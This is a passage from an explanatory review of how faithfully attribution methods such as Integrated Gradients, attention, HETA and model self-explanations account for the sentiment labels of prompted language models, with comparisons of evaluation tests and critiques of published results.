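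On a question-answering dataset, where the answer is usually in one short passage, Integrated Gradients had a total of 61.6, compared with 1.8 for the random ranking. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the poorer results on IMDb to sentiment being spread over many words. Success at finding the source of a factual answer is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain a sentiment label.

The test has some familiar faults. It tracks the correct label rather than the one the model chose, and Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may be out of distribution. They compared their method with a different kind of intervention only for the model's internal components, and on a task unrelated to sentiment.

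### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan found a fault in soft perturbation, the random blanking that Zhao and Aletras proposed. In the sufficiency test, a token's score is its probability of being kept, so the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores. A method with larger scores keeps more of the review and may do better for that reason alone. With Llama on IMDb, the test kept an average of 18 words for Integrated Gradients, 80 for random scores and 62 for Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method. Random scores got a higher sufficiency result (0.132) than Integrated Gradients (0.089), possibly only because they kept more than four times as much text.

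They correct for this as follows:

1. Choose a target π for the average share of tokens to keep.
2. Raise all of a method's scores to the same power α, choosing α so that the new scores average π. This doesn't change the order of the words.
3. Blank tokens at random, using the new scores as probabilities of keeping each token for sufficiency and of removing it for comprehensiveness.
4. Measure how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens move from their original values, and divide by how far they move when the whole input is blank. For sufficiency, subtract the result from 1 and count anything negative as zero.
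5. Repeat for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

In this invented example, two methods rank four words in the same order, but method B gives larger scores.

| Word | Method A | Method B | Method A, matched to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| truly | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| superb | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| film | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Expected words kept | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

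Without matching, the test would keep almost twice as much text for B. Matching to a target of 0.45 sets α to ½ for A and 1 for B, which makes the two sets of scores identical, so the test rates them equally. Matching also removes the advantage of an attribution that gives every word the same high score, because at any target such an attribution amounts to blanking words at random.

Some choices still affect the result. Integrated Gradients produces negative scores, but the formulas start from scores between 0 and 1, so whoever runs the test has to choose how to convert them. Step 4 counts any change in the output, including one that makes the model more confident of the same label. Zhao and Aletras blanked some of the numbers in each token's embedding, but the published formula blanks whole tokens, so each altered review is still missing entire words, much as in an ordinary deletion test.

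#### Integrated Gradients after matching

Huang and Chan tested 2,000 texts each from IMDb and SST-2. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, Integrated Gradients did better than random scores on all four sufficiency results but worse on three of the four comprehensiveness results. In an earlier version of the paper, which averaged over 3 random blankings per text instead of 15, random scores did better on six of the eight results, so small differences in this test call for caution.

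The table gives their results for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | IMDb, suff. | IMDb, compr. | SST-2, suff. | SST-2, compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.707 | 0.182 | 0.595 | 0.308 |
| Gradient times input | 0.698 | 0.170 | 0.630 | 0.266 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.745 | 0.185 | 0.684 | 0.312 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.735 | 0.211 | 0.676 | 0.334 |
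| Grad-ELLM | 0.715 | 0.207 | 0.659 | 0.323 |

Integrated Gradients has the best sufficiency of the methods tested on both datasets, but its comprehensiveness is almost the same as that of random scores. The smaller models show a similar split in ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which removed or restored 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and measured how readily the prediction flipped. Integrated Gradients beat the random ranking in all four insertion tests but lost to it in three of the four deletion tests. Attention beat the random ranking in all eight tests, so removing certain words evidently did matter, and Integrated Gradients ranked many of those words too low.

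Huang and Chan also repeated the soft tests with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text, so that blanking a token removes its content without changing how the model distributes its attention. Integrated Gradients beat random scores on seven of the eight sentiment results. The exception was comprehensiveness for Mistral on SST-2, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.779 and random scores got 1.031. A value above 1 means that blanking part of the input moved the output further than blanking all of it, so this result probably doesn't show that random scores had found the important words.

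### Does Integrated Gradients fail on flat paths?

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue that Integrated Gradients can miss influential inputs if the path from the baseline runs through a region where the output is flat. Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with the baseline at (−1, −1) and the input at (0, 0). Along the straight line between them, x₁ + x₂ − 2 rises from −4 to −2, so the output and its gradients stay at zero and both features get a score of zero. But raising x₁ to 2.1, with x₂ still at 0, would raise the output to 0.1.

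The calculation is right, but the output is zero at both the baseline and the input, so completeness requires the scores to add up to zero. The example shows that Integrated Gradients doesn't predict what would happen if x₁ took a value beyond the input, which is a separate question. Bilodeau and colleagues had already proved a broader limit of this kind.

Completeness also restricts when the problem can arise. If the logit of "Positive" is 10 for the baseline input and 13 for the review, the logit can't be flat along the whole path, because the gradients have to account for the rise of 3. Pramanik and colleagues extend their argument to smooth functions whose gradients are tiny but not zero. Completeness restricts this case too, since a path with only tiny gradients can't produce a large difference in output.

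However, an approximation with too few steps can fail. Suppose the whole rise of 3 happens between 51 and 55 per cent of the way along the path. With 16 equal steps, the algorithm computes gradients at 50 and 56.25 per cent but not in between, so every word gets a score of zero. The scores then add up to 0 instead of 3, so the user can tell that more steps are needed.

HETA combines second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, with attention and the effect of masking each token. The comparisons with Integrated Gradients don't involve sentiment. One uses texts similar to the hybrid documents that Poerner and colleagues built. It joins part of a story to a science passage that answers a question, then subtracts the attribution in the story from the attribution in the passage. Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so it gave more attribution to the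 irrelevant story. But the attributions are supposed to add up to 1, and HETA's are never negative, so its score should be between −1 and 1. The paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so either the definition or the figures must be wrong.

The other main comparison uses soft perturbation and does not match the amount of text removed for each method. On one dataset with the language model GPT-J, HETA has a comprehensiveness of 10.3 and Integrated Gradients has 1.87. If HETA's attribution scores are larger on average, the test also removed more text for HETA, which may explain part of the gap.

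### Asking the model for its reasons

A generative model can also be prompted to name the words that led to its label, which takes little compute and no access to the weights. Brandl and Eberle compared such self-explanations with human rationales on 263 SST sentences. They prompted each model for a label and, if it was correct, for the words that supported it. The human rationale consisted of the words chosen by about half or more of a sentence's annotators, who numbered eight on average.

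To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the words that people and models had chosen, one at a time, and measured the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the other answer. The chosen words were unranked, so the researchers first masked the word whose removal reduced the gap most, then the word that reduced it most after that, and so on. They also masked tokens in order of their scores from two attribution methods, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, but did not test Integrated Gradients.

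Self-explanations from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were at least as faithful overall as human rationales, especially over the first 10 per cent of tokens masked, which is about two words in an average SST sentence of 18 tokens. Relevance propagation and gradient times input were both worse than self-explanations at finding the first few influential tokens, though relevance propagation was the better of the two.

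The comparison with attributions favors the self-explanations, because the search used the results of masking to put their words in the best order it could find. When Brandl and Eberle masked the self-explanations in random order, the effect was weaker. The attributions had to rank every token, including those in the instructions, without a search to improve the order. Comparing self-explanations with human rationales is fairer because the search ordered both, although a longer list of words gives it more orders to choose from.

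The result also doesn't show that the models can observe their own reasoning. On SST, a model could pick out the words that usually express sentiment, which are often the ones that influence its label. Brandl and Eberle found no meaningful difference between the words that people and models chose most often. A useful control would be to mask the words that Llama chose and then have Mistral classify the sentence. If this affected Mistral's classification as much as masking Mistral's own choices did, the self-explanations would reflect general knowledge about sentiment more than anything specific to the model. Brandl and Eberle also cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT on SST, in which neither self-explanations nor attributions stood out as the most faithful.

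### Which earlier findings have been retested?

In prompted models, the modest advantage of Integrated Gradients over random deletion holds better for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. Chrysostomou and Aletras found the opposite on BERT, where its lead was larger on comprehensiveness. They also found Integrated Gradients and gradient times input almost equal, but in prompted models, as in smaller classifiers, the choice of test can reverse their ranking. Integrated Gradients is well ahead in the IMDb test by Jantsch and colleagues, but gradient times input did better when Huang and Chan deleted words from the prompts of the same model, with 0.193 against 0.169 on IMDb and 0.306 against 0.282 on SST-2.

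The effect of the baseline input remains largely unknown. The mask token, which worked well with BERT, isn't available in models trained only to predict the next token. Huang and Chan kept their software's default settings except for the number of steps and the batch size, so their results don't show how much another baseline would change the scores.

These studies also don't repeat the tests with synonym swaps, randomised models or planted words on sentiment classification. Pramanik and colleagues tested stability by adding noise and rephrasing sentences, but on questions about short stories. Prompting adds another source of variation, because two instructions that mean the same thing may lead the model to rely on different words. One could test this by rewording the instruction for the same review and comparing the attribution scores when the label doesn't change.

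Prompting might make it easier to test attributions with planted words, since a developer could write the rule into the prompt instead of training a new model. For example, the rule could be to answer "Negative" whenever a review mentions a certain actor. If swapping the actor's name for another reliably changed the answer in otherwise positive reviews, the name would be a known cause, and a faithful attribution should give it a high score. A model may process a stated rule differently from a pattern it learned in training, so an attribution method that passes this test might still miss a shortcut the model learned by accident.
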